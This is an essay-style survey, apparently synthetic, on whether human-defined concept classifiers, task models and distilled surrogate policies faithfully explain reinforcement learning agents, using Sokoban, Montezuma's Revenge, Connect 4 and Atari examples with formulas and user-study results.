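# Do human-defined concept classifiers explain reinforcement learning agents faithfully?

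## What it means for a concept-based explanation of an agent to be faithful

A concept-based explanation describes why an AI system acts as it does in terms that people chose in advance. For a chess program, the terms might be "the king is unsafe" or "White has both bishops"; for a program that plays a video game, "there is a skull on the left". These terms are familiar to people, but they may not give the program's actual reasons for a move, and checking whether they do is harder than it looks.

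Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment returns a reward and a new state (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its actions. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect to collect from a given situation onwards.

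In most modern agents, a neural network computes both the policy and the value estimate. The network takes an observation, written as a list of numbers, and transforms it layer by layer into new numbers called activations. Many of these networks end in two "heads" that use the same activations. The policy head scores each possible action, and the value head estimates future reward.

Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is a convenient example. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the agent moves around walls on an 8 × 8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains an extra 10 for getting the last box onto a target. It pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot push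 a box into a wall or another box. It also cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

### Concepts and the classifiers that detect them

A concept is a property of a situation that people name and define. Formally, it is a function from situations to values. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which looked for human chess concepts inside a self-taught chess program, defines a concept as any function that people specify on the network's input. Its simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. In Sokoban, a concept might return the number of empty targets, or whether a given box can no longer reach a target.

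In reinforcement learning, a concept can depend on the agent's future behavior. For example, "the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square" can't be determined from the board alone, because it depends on what this particular agent goes on to do. Bush and colleagues therefore define such a concept as a function of the square, the current board, the boards the agent has already observed in the episode, and the agent's parameters (the numbers that training has fixed in its network).

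A concept classifier is a trained function that reports whether a concept is present. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, whose method describes a task in its user's terms, assign one yes-or-no classifier to each concept and note that it can learn from either of two inputs: the states of the game, or the activations inside the agent. A classifier that reads only the board or the screen is a state classifier. One that reads activations is a probe. Probes are usually linear, which means that they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and, for a yes-or-no concept, squash the total into a number between 0 and 1:

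g(z) = σ(w · z + b)

where z stands for the activations, w for the weights, b for a constant and σ for the squashing function. The researcher adjusts w and b until the output matches the concept's labels on a set of example positions.

A state classifier for "this box is stuck" takes only the board as input, so it returns the same answer whichever agent is playing, and even when none is. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence about any agent. A probe's output depends on the agent, but a probe can be right about the board without revealing anything about the agent's choice.

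### One sentence, four readings

Suppose a Sokoban agent stands beside a box. Pushing the box directly would send it into a corner, and the agent walks round to push it from another side. Someone explains, "It goes round because the box would get stuck." That explanation can mean at least four different things.

| What the sentence describes | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
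| The task | After the direct push, no player could finish the level | A solution that starts with the direct push |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent goes round when the direct push would strand a box, and pushes when it would not | Boards on which it strands the box, or makes the detour for nothing |
| The information the network holds | Someone can predict from the activations whether the box would get stuck | Probes that do no better than chance on new boards |
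| The computation that chose the action | The network's representation of "would get stuck" helped to produce the detour | A change to that representation that leaves the detour in place |

The sentence can easily be true on one reading and false on another. Suppose an agent has learned only to keep boxes away from walls. Boxes against walls are often stuck, so on most boards this agent moves exactly as if it were avoiding stuck boxes. The sentence is then true of the task and nearly true of the behaviour. A probe for "would get stuck" may also score well, because it can use whatever activations encode walls. But the sentence is false as an account of the computation, because it replaces the agent's actual reason, the wall, with "stuck", a proxy that correlates with it. A board with a target on the wall would reveal the error, because a box against that wall can still slide along to the target,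 yet the agent would still keep boxes away from the wall.

Researchers want different readings, and not all of them want the last one. Sreedharan and colleagues state that they take no position on how AI systems reach their decisions; they want the decision to make sense in the user's vocabulary, the full set of concepts available to the explanation. Milani and colleagues exclude work that explains only the environment from their survey. The distinction between task and behaviour also matters outside games. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) argues that describing the behaviour of a network that predicts numerical quantities does not by itself describe the structure in the data it learned from. All four kinds of description are useful. A player who wants to get better at Sokoban needs only the description of the task. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent on unfamiliar boards needs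 to know about the computation, because the wall-avoiding agent and the agent that detects stuck boxes will behave differently there.

### Faithful, plausible, and in agreement

An explanation is faithful when the reasons it states are the ones that produced the agent's choice, so that changing those reasons changes the choice as the explanation predicts. Definitions vary, but most go back to a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for natural language processing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separated faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

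People's judgements cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. The same concern applies to explanations of agents. Milani and colleagues caution against rationalisations of an agent's behaviour that are plausible but not valid, and Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based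 Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, sees a basic tension between explanations that people can readily use and explanations that reflect what drives the decision.

Faithfulness also gets mixed up with action agreement, which applies when the explanation is itself a model that can play. Such a model is a surrogate: a simpler model, for instance a small decision tree, that someone trains to copy the agent and then explains in its stead. *ReShap* (2026) gives the usual formula, under the name "fidelity":

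F = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[surrogate's action in s = agent's action in s]

Each situation in the set S of tested situations adds 1 to the sum if the surrogate and the agent choose the same action and 0 if they do not, so F is the share of tested situations in which their actions match. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead treats "fidelity and faithfulness" as one metric and measures it by removing whatever the explanation marks as critical and recording how far the agent's performance falls.

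Action agreement supports a claim of faithfulness only under the assumption, spelled out by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. One direction is reasonable, because a surrogate that pushes a box where the agent goes around it misrepresents the agent. But two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. A surrogate built on "stuck" would match the wall-avoiding agent's moves on many boards. The score also depends on the choice of test positions S, and *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes this point about surrogates in general. If 95 of 100 test positions are empty corridors and the surrogate gets only those right, it scores 95% but is wrong every time a box is at risk.

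*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead counts an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people predict what the model will do in similar cases. This definition is easy to test and captures much of what people want from an explanation, but it also accepts explanations that cite a good proxy for what the agent actually uses. For example, "The box would get stuck" helps an observer predict what the wall-avoiding agent will do on most boards, and the test reveals the error only if the similar cases include a target on a wall.

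Jacovi and Goldberg add that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, perhaps only for some tasks or some regions of the input. For example, an explanation of a Sokoban agent might be faithful when boxes are near corners but not when two boxes block each other.

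### Two formal definitions

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) holds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through indirect measures, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. This is only partly true of a game-playing network, since anyone with the network can record every activation. But the recorded values alone don't show which activations amount to a reason. Two recent definitions try to identify those activations through interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an activation made to see whether behaviour changes.

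Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study driving models that take in camera images and write out their reasoning before they steer. The text has three steps: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre such as "keep lane" (z₃). The model is mechanistically faithful if these steps are causal mediators of the action, that is, if the observation o influences the action a only by way of them. For the last step the condition reads:

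p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

The term "do" marks an intervention in which a researcher replaces whatever manoeuvre the model wrote with another one, z₃′. The equation requires the action to follow from the new manoeuvre alone. If the researcher changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the camera image must not restore the old plan through a side channel. If the researcher changes an earlier step, the model regenerates the later steps from it, and the action has to follow from those. The stated reason should also matter when the outside world changes. If a model says it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, it should drive straight on once the tree is gone.

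Since such interventions are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues also define behavioural faithfulness, a weaker test that needs only the recorded text and action. It checks five pairs for consistency, including the scene and its description, and the justification and the path driven. A record passes only if every pair is consistent. If the checks are error-free, a mechanistically faithful model always passes, but an unfaithful model can also pass if it computes its path in some other way and still produces consistent text.

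A Sokoban agent writes no such text, so to apply the definition, researchers must identify which activations represent "the box would get stuck" before they can overwrite them. The ban on side channels is also too strict for a single concept, since the agent must also consider its own position and where the walls are. The concept should only have to be one mediator among several.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build in room for partial explanations. Their definition covers explanations that give each input or concept a number for its contribution to the output. It is always relative to a named family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it has two conditions. Agreement requires that the numbers predict what the interventions do:

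|observed change in the output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Suppose an explanation attributes a 3-point drop in the score of the direct push to the concept "would get stuck". A researcher removes the concept from the activations, and the score rises by 2.8. If the tolerance is 0.5, the explanation passes for that intervention. The intervention must also be valid, meaning that the model's training prepared it for the altered activations. If an edit produces activations that never occur in play, the agent's reaction may show only how the network behaves on meaningless activations.

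For concepts, Madsen and colleagues accept edits that stay within the range of activations already observed. A careful experimenter can meet that standard on an existing agent, whereas a strict reading of validity would disqualify most experiments on ordinary Sokoban agents because they aren't trained on edited activations. Madsen and colleagues also separate the causal question of whether an explanation predicts an internal variable's effect from the semantic question of whether it names the variable correctly. For example, a variable labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender. In Sokoban, an explanation could predict a variable's effect exactly but wrongly label it "stuck" when it responds to every box near a wall.

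### Two gaps between having a concept and acting on it

A concept is decodable when a probe can predict it from the agent's activations. It is used when its internal representation affects what the agent does. A decodable concept may be unused because, in many agents, the policy head and value head draw on the same activations. For example, the activations may encode that a box is stuck because this helps the value head lower its estimate of future reward, while the policy head picks moves by other means. A probe would find the concept, but deleting it would not change the agent's moves. Correlation can also make an unused concept decodable, as with the wall-avoiding agent. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving policy in which "passenger pickup" becomes active although it does not affect the action.

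Researchers who work with probes accept the limitation. McGrath and colleagues write that their method measures correlation, not causation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that concept-based methods typically support only correlational claims unless combined with interventions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point about probes on language models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a work on image networks, reports that activations can also influence the output even where a probe recovers little from them. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the agent ignores the concept.

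The other gap comes from the vocabulary, because an agent may act on something people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so that some concepts belong to machines alone. They suggest, for example, that move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players, may have rested on a pattern no human had thought of. One surprising move is weak evidence for a concept behind it, but the general idea has other support. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues on philosophical grounds that what networks learn often fails to match the natural variables of their subject, and Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have a human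 description.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description might replace the missing word, but argue that such descriptions would be too unwieldy to reason with. They also warn of confirmation bias, since researchers who look for human concepts in a network tend to be pleased when they find them. Concept classifiers do not correct this bias, because each one detects only its own concept and none can show that the agent's real reason is missing from the list. Sreedharan and colleagues' method does signal when the user's concepts cannot account for a failed action, but the signal means that the vocabulary is too poor to describe the task. Madsen and colleagues come closer to detecting a missing reason by requiring an explanation to include its residual, the part of the output that no named concept accounts for.

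Interventions are better at showing that an agent uses a concept than at showing that an explanation is complete. To find out whether an agent uses the concept "the box would get stuck", a researcher can change the agent's representation of it and see whether the next move changes. If it does, the concept had some influence, but something without a name that nobody thought to change may have had more.

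## Task models written in the user's concepts, and how users respond to them

A system can explain a plan in human concepts without looking inside the agent that made it. It needs a simulator of the task, where it can try out actions, and classifiers that recognise the user's concepts in the simulator's states. Sreedharan and colleagues built a method that uses both, and people found its explanations useful, although the explanations describe only the task.

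### From a user's question to an answer

The method's running example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which a character climbs and jumps through rooms full of traps. The agent starts on the highest platform and has to fetch a key. It plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and reach the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why the character doesn't walk left instead of jumping. Researchers call this alternative plan a foil, and the system has to show why it is worse.

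It starts by running the foil in the simulator. A transition function, T(s, a), gives the state that follows when the character takes action a in state s, or a failure symbol, ⊥, if the action is impossible or fatal. A cost function assigns a cost to each action. The foil is worse than the plan if one of its actions leads to ⊥, as walking into the skull does, or if it reaches the key at a higher cost.

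A user who watches a replay of the failure may still not recognise which feature of the scene caused it, so the system translates states into the user's concepts. The expression C(s) stands for the list of concepts that the classifiers detect in state s, such as "on the lowest platform" and "skull on the left".

The translation aims at a symbolic model of the game, which lists each action's preconditions (what has to be true for the action to work), effects and cost, all in the user's concepts. This model only has to be right near the plan and the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues call it a local symbolic approximation for a set of states Ŝ if, for every state s in Ŝ and every action a,

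a_sym(C(s)) = C(T(s, a)) and cost_sym(C(s), a) = cost(s, a)

and if its goal consists of the concepts that all goal states in Ŝ share. The first equation means that the order of translating and acting makes no difference: applying the symbolic action to the concept list gives the same list as acting in the game and then translating the result. The definition compares the symbolic model with the simulator, and the agent's policy does not appear in it.

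A task model written in concepts always exists if the states and actions are finite, but the proof relies on a separate concept for every state. A user's 10 or 20 concepts may not be enough to build one.

The system does not build the whole model. To explain a failed action, it looks for one missing precondition by elimination:

1. It lists the concepts that were absent in the state where the action failed. Any missing precondition must be among them.
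2. It takes random walks from states in the plan or the foil, and stops each walk after a set number of steps to stay nearby.
3. Whenever it reaches a state where the action works, it strikes out every candidate that is absent there, since an action cannot work without its preconditions.
4. It stops when it has used up its budget of samples, and returns a surviving candidate.

Suppose move-left fails in a state where the concepts "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key" are all absent. A random walk then reaches a state where move-left works and only "no skull on the left" is present. Since move-left worked without the other two, the system rules them out and explains that move-left failed because the skull was on the left.

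Elimination is better at ruling concepts out than at confirming them. If the character happened to stand on the right-hand side of the platform in every sampled state where move-left worked, "on the right-hand side" would also remain a possible precondition. More varied samples would eliminate that concept, but not one that is always present when the real precondition is.

If every candidate is eliminated, the system reports that the vocabulary is incomplete, because no concept in it separates the failure from the successes. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, then have the system ask the user for more concepts. But classifier errors can also eliminate every candidate. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, some classifiers missed concepts that were present, which eliminated the correct precondition and left no candidates. Sreedharan and colleagues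 therefore switched to a version that lowers a candidate's probability after a contrary observation and drops the candidate only when that probability falls below 1%.

When the user's foil would work but costs more than the system's plan, the explanation gives a minimum cost for an action in states that contain a particular concept. For example, if the foil is to attack the skull, an action that the researchers added to the game for illustration, the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. The system sets this bound at the lowest cost it has sampled for the action when the concept is present. It adds up the bounds along the foil and stops once the total exceeds the plan's cost of 20. It tries combinations of concepts only if the bounds from single concepts are too weak. Because the system may not have sampled the lowest-cost case, the true minimum may be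 below 500.

### How confident the system is in its answer

The system attaches a probability to each explanation. If a concept is a precondition, it is present every time the action works. If it is not, the method assumes that it turns up in those states as often as anywhere else, a share p of the time. By Bayes' rule, each time the system sees the concept in a state where the action works,

new odds = old odds × 1/p

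If a concept occurs in one state in five and the starting odds are even, one sighting multiplies the odds by 5, which gives a probability of 83%, and a second sighting raises it to 96%. If the concept occurs in 95% of states, each sighting multiplies the odds by only 1.05, so one sighting raises the probability to 51% and ten raise it to 63%.

This is why the system reported a confidence of only 0.511 for one correct answer in Montezuma's Revenge. Three of the four preconditions there were absences, such as "not on the rope". The concepts occurred in 0.05% to 20.6% of sampled states, so their negations held in 79.4% to 99.95% of them. A concept present in 99.95% of states must be seen about 88 times before confidence in it rises from 0.5 to 0.511. The system still picked the right precondition because it had ruled out all the other candidates after around 100 samples. A user who accepted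 only explanations with a confidence above 0.6 would not have seen this one.

Confidence can also be too high. The calculation in the experiments treats concepts as independent, but Sreedharan and colleagues note that many of the concepts people gave them were correlated or had the same meaning. A concept that often occurs with the true precondition appears in successful states more often than p, so the formula raises its confidence in that concept too much with each observation. In one Sokoban variant, the researchers found that irrelevant concepts were nearly as common in states where an action worked as in other states, with a gap of at most 0.018. The corresponding assumption for costs was less accurate, with gaps of up to about 0.11.

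Even a perfect score would be a probability about the rules of the game, not the probability that an agent jumped because of the skull.

### What the experiments tested

The researchers tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge and on two altered versions of Sokoban. In one version, each push of the box carries a larger penalty unless the player has first turned on a switch. In the other, pushing from certain pink cells carries a larger penalty.

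| | Montezuma's Revenge | Sokoban with a switch | Sokoban with pink cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the concepts | The researchers, ten for each of two rooms | Six graduate students; 18 of their 25 concepts | Seven graduate students; 32 of their 38 concepts |
| What the classifiers read | The game's memory | Images of the board | Images of the board |
| Average classifier accuracy | 99.72% | 99.46% | 99.34% |
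| Average confidence in the right answer | 0.50 in one room, 0.86 in the other | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

The system also considered the negation of every concept, which doubled each list. It found the correct precondition or cost rule in every case. (The average of 0.50 comes from an appendix and does not fit with the main text, where 0.511 is the lowest confidence of all, but both figures are close to a coin toss.)

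The researchers produced both these plans and the foils by playing the games themselves, so none of the plans came from a trained agent. All the classifiers were state classifiers, not probes.

The user studies tested whether people prefer such explanations and whether they learn from them. In the preference study, participants chose between a concept explanation and a shorter baseline. For failed actions, the baseline gave only the failed action and its state, and 19 of 20 people preferred the concept explanation. For costly foils, the baseline listed the cost of each step, and 16 of 20 preferred the concept explanation according to the main results. The appendix gives 14 of 20, which would fall just short of significance at the 5% level even in a one-sided test. Participants rated the explanation they had chosen as only moderately complete, at 3.5 out of 5 for failures and 3.2 for costs.

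In the learning study, people played the Sokoban variant in which the box will not move until the switch is on. Whenever a player broke a rule, the game showed an explanation and started again. One group of 23 saw concept explanations, and another of 25 saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output. On average, the concept group finished in 43.8 seconds and 35.9 steps, and the saliency group in 134.2 seconds and 52.6 steps. Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers had discarded 12 of 60 responses because those participants did not confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

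The concept explanation gave players the rule they were missing. The saliency map covered the switch but could not show that it had to be on. The comparison is therefore good evidence that stating a rule in words helps people learn it. Oddly, the explanation that helped less was the one computed from an agent's network, because the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent only to produce the saliency maps.

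The concept explanations are faithful to the simulator. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati write that it "effectively acts as the robot model", which is fair for some agents. A planner that searches for routes in the simulator rejects the walk to the left because the simulator returns ⊥, and "the skull was on the left" puts that result in the user's words. But an agent whose network maps the screen directly to an action may never use such a model. Sreedharan and colleagues write that their explanations are sound if the agent reasons correctly over its model, but may otherwise lead people to give the agent "undeserved trust".

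### State2Explanation

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) include a trained agent and set stricter requirements for concepts. A concept must come from human knowledge of the domain, apply to many situations and be relevant to the goal. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but the position of a single knight does not.

Their system learns to match moves with sentences. It turns each move and each explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart:

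L = (1/N) · Σ (‖move embedding − explanation embedding‖ − y)²

where N is the number of training pairs and y is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. To explain a new move, the system retrieves the sentence whose embedding is closest. In Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, it might advise playing column 4 because that takes the centre and makes three in a row. In Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, it might recommend the left engine because that reduces tilt.

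The training moves came from an expert agent, but the labels came from rules about the game state. For example, a Connect 4 move is labeled "blocks an opponent's win" if it puts a token at the end of the opponent's three in a row. The system works out the move from the boards before and after it, without using the agent's activations. It would therefore give the same explanation for the same move by a person or a random player. It retrieved the right explanation about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander.

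Das and colleagues also used the explanations in training. They gave MuZero, a reinforcement learning program that learns its own model of a game, an extra reward whenever their system found a meaningful explanation for its move. In Connect 4, the extra rewards let MuZero reach a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples. In Lunar Lander, it learned about as fast as with a reward function written by experts. The concepts influenced what these agents learned, unlike those in the Montezuma's Revenge explanations. But an agent could earn the reward for blocking wins by relying on a proxy, so the experiment does not establish that the trained network uses the concept.

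Participants in the user studies played three scored games, watched or played with an expert agent under one of several explanation conditions, and then played three more games. In Connect 4, with 75 participants, concept explanations improved scores more than no explanation, a bare statement of the move, or a comparison of the moves' estimated values. In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants, concept explanations raised scores significantly only when the researchers both removed the less urgent concepts and merged repeated steps into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

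Three details limit what these gains show about the agent. The scores came from the reward functions used in training, and in Connect 4 those functions award points for the same concepts that the explanations mention. A player who followed the advice could therefore score higher without winning more often. People playing Connect 4 also did about as well with the system's explanations as with error-free ones, although the system was wrong in 13.9% of cases. With about 15 people per condition, the study could have missed a modest difference, but its results did not reveal the system's errors. In Lunar Lander, the researchers made the explanations more useful by rewording and shortening them, which did not change their connection to the agent's computation.

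### Does an explanation have to mirror the agent?

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems should explain themselves in symbols people already understand, whatever representations the systems use internally, because communication between people and AI should serve the people. They see little reason to expect that concepts a machine develops for efficiency will match human ones, and they call having people learn the machine's representations a poor way to design our future. They also reject exchanging raw material such as videos and highlighted images, because they think it puts too much strain on people when a task involves long sequences of decisions.

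A shared vocabulary also lets people respond to the system, for example by adding a constraint or stating a preference. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the vocabulary will be incomplete and that classifiers will make mistakes. If a system becomes better than people at a task, it may have to teach them new concepts. They imagine that AI systems will eventually have a "symbolic persona", which presents the system in symbols that need not resemble its inner workings, and suggest that humans may have evolved something similar.

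The case is strongest when the listener wants to know which plan is better. If a person and a system are planning a route together and the bridge is closed, the closure is a good reason to go another way, however the system found the route. Sreedharan and colleagues borrow the term "preference account" for this kind of explanation and say that the soundness of the agent's own reasoning then does not matter. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It argues that the text a model generates before answering is there to help the model, and that people should not use how that text reads to judge whether the answer is trustworthy.

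An explanation drawn from a task model can mislead a user who wants to predict what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has memorised a sequence of button presses that happens to clear the skull. The explanation that walking left would have failed because of the skull is still true. But if the skull moves, the agent will jump at the old spot and then walk into the skull. A user who took the explanation as the agent's reason would have expected the agent to adjust.

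Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) separates explanations based on a system's decision process from rationalisations after the fact. It says that knowing which kind one has is vital for correcting faults, predicting behaviour in critical systems or holding someone accountable, but that users may be unable to tell the two apart.

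Task models are particularly weak at explaining an agent's faults. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation method must work for wrong decisions as well as right ones. The method in *Bridging the Gap* explains why the user's alternative is worse than the agent's plan. If the alternative is as good or better, the system can switch to it. That is sensible for a planning assistant, but it doesn't explain why the agent preferred the inferior plan, which is what someone debugging the agent most needs to know.

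An agent's expectations can also differ from the facts of the task. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of games. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because it expected too many losing hands. A correct model of blackjack contains the true odds, so it cannot reveal this mistaken expectation.

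One also cannot always recover the expectation afterwards from the agent's value estimates. Yau and colleagues give a small example in which an agent goes up or down, then makes one more choice. On either route, the best final choice earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Both opening moves therefore have a value of 2, so the values don't show which route the agent expects to take. The proof covers inference from values alone, and the agent's later choices or activations might still provide the answer. Yau and colleagues instead record, during training, how often the agent expects to visit each state. Multiplying those expected visits by the rewards is guaranteed to reproduce the agent's value estimates exactly if the agent stores its values in a table that starts at zero, but they have no such guarantee for neural networks.

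Much of the argument for symbols holds despite these objections. Kambhampati and colleagues make a good case that explanations should be in human terms, but an explanation in human terms can still be right or wrong about the agent. For example, "It jumped because of the skull" uses the listener's vocabulary and makes a claim that someone could test by moving the skull.

### What user studies can show

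User studies measure how explanations affect people, and several of their measures have little to do with the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings of confidence or understanding are only users' opinions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which compares useful explanations with "placebic" ones that only look like explanations, also concludes that researchers should not rely on users' ratings without objective measures. Its participants had no expertise in the task or in machine learning, and experts' ratings may be more informative. Task performance is objective, but Gyevnar and Towers note that people can complete a task without an explanation. The Sokoban players who learned about the switch did better because they knew the rule, which would have helped them regardless of what any agent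 was computing.

A study can better test what users learn about a particular agent by asking about something that differs between agents. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. The researchers could check the answers because they had set the goals themselves.

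| Explanation | Correct answers (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not track how often they were right. With the descriptions of the next action, accuracy even fell as confidence rose. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks may disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. If so, even an accurate map could mislead people, so this result does not show whether the maps were unfaithful.

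A task model would do badly on this test. The explanation "Moving left fails because there is a ghost on the left" describes the game, so it would be the same for all four agents and wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. It would also get the reason backwards for the agent that is rewarded for dying, because that agent is looking for the ghost.

Users can identify an agent's goal without learning how it computes its moves, since two agents with the same goal can choose them in different ways. The most successful explanation was a video, which shows the agent's behaviour but not the network that produced it.

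One of the measures that Gyevnar and Towers propose comes closer to the definition of faithfulness. Participants see a situation and say which change to it would make the agent act differently. In the skull example, they would predict whether the agent still jumps once the skull is gone, and those who trusted the explanation would be wrong about the memorising agent. Such a study needs a control group that sees no explanation, because people can often guess the answer from their own knowledge of the game. It also has to test the changes that separate the stated reason from its proxies. The correct answers come from running the agent, so a researcher who can write down the prediction that follows from the explanation can check it without any participants. Participants add evidence of whether people draw the right prediction from the explanation.

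## Copies of the agent that match its actions

A surrogate learns from one agent's recorded choices, a process called policy distillation. It therefore depends on that agent, whereas a task model gives the same explanation for every agent that jumps over the skull.

### Training the copy and reading it

Many surrogates are decision trees. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance, and each chain of answers ends in an action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) follows the usual procedure for a team of agents that communicate with one another. The researchers recorded 100,000 situations along with the agents' actions, described each situation by 50 features, and fitted a tree for each agent that kept the number of mismatches as low as possible:

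mismatches = Σ 1[T(x) ≠ a]

where x is the list of features, a is the agent's action and T(x) is the tree's action. They then measured action agreement, the share of situations in which tree and agent choose the same action, on 20,000 further situations.

Trees with up to 15 levels contained about 1,800 questions each. A tree of that size is too large to understand as a whole, but a reader can follow any single decision, which passes through at most 15 questions. The distance to the nearest target appeared in 18% of the questions, the number of communication links in 12% and the distance to the boundary in 9%. These shares show which features the tree needed to reproduce the actions, but they don't rank what the agent attends to. If the agent responds to something that usually goes along with the distance to a target, the tree will test the distance instead.

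A copy trained only on the agent's own play can also make a wrong move that takes it into a situation the agent never reached. It has no example to follow there, so its errors accumulate. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses an algorithm called DAgger, which also collects situations that the copy, a decision tree, reaches during training and trains it on the agent's choices there.

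### High agreement, poor play, and the reverse

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied agents that play two Atari games, Ms. Pacman and Road Runner. They extended SILVER, an earlier method for tasks with only two actions. Their version uses Shapley values, which measure each feature's average effect on the agent's output across all combinations of the other features. The method groups situations with similar Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds a situation about equally far from both and records the action the agent would choose there. The copy is trained only on these borderline situations, 36 for the nine actions in Ms. Pacman and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner.

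*ReShap*, a follow-up by the same researchers and Pengfei Guo, trains on every situation recorded in the agent's play instead of the borderline cases. It also adds Lunar Lander. Both works compare decision trees with logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features and picks the highest. In the table, DQN and PPO are two standard algorithms for training agents, and return is the total reward in an episode.

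| Surrogate | Game and agent | Action agreement | Return compared with the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Qian and Zhao) | Ms. Pacman, PPO | 82.9% | Clearly lower |
| Decision tree (Qian and Zhao) | Road Runner, DQN | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| Decision tree (*ReShap*) | Lunar Lander, DQN | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression (*ReShap*) | Lunar Lander, DQN | 73.0% | 198.4% |

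A surrogate can agree with the agent on most steps and still get a different return, partly because some actions matter much more than others and partly because small differences accumulate. If a surrogate matches the agent at 78% of steps and its errors are independent, it has about an 8% chance of matching ten steps in a row. The surrogate in the last row gets almost twice the agent's return, so it must land well by doing something the agent doesn't. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants a good controller, but a higher return than the agent's counts against the surrogate as an explanation.

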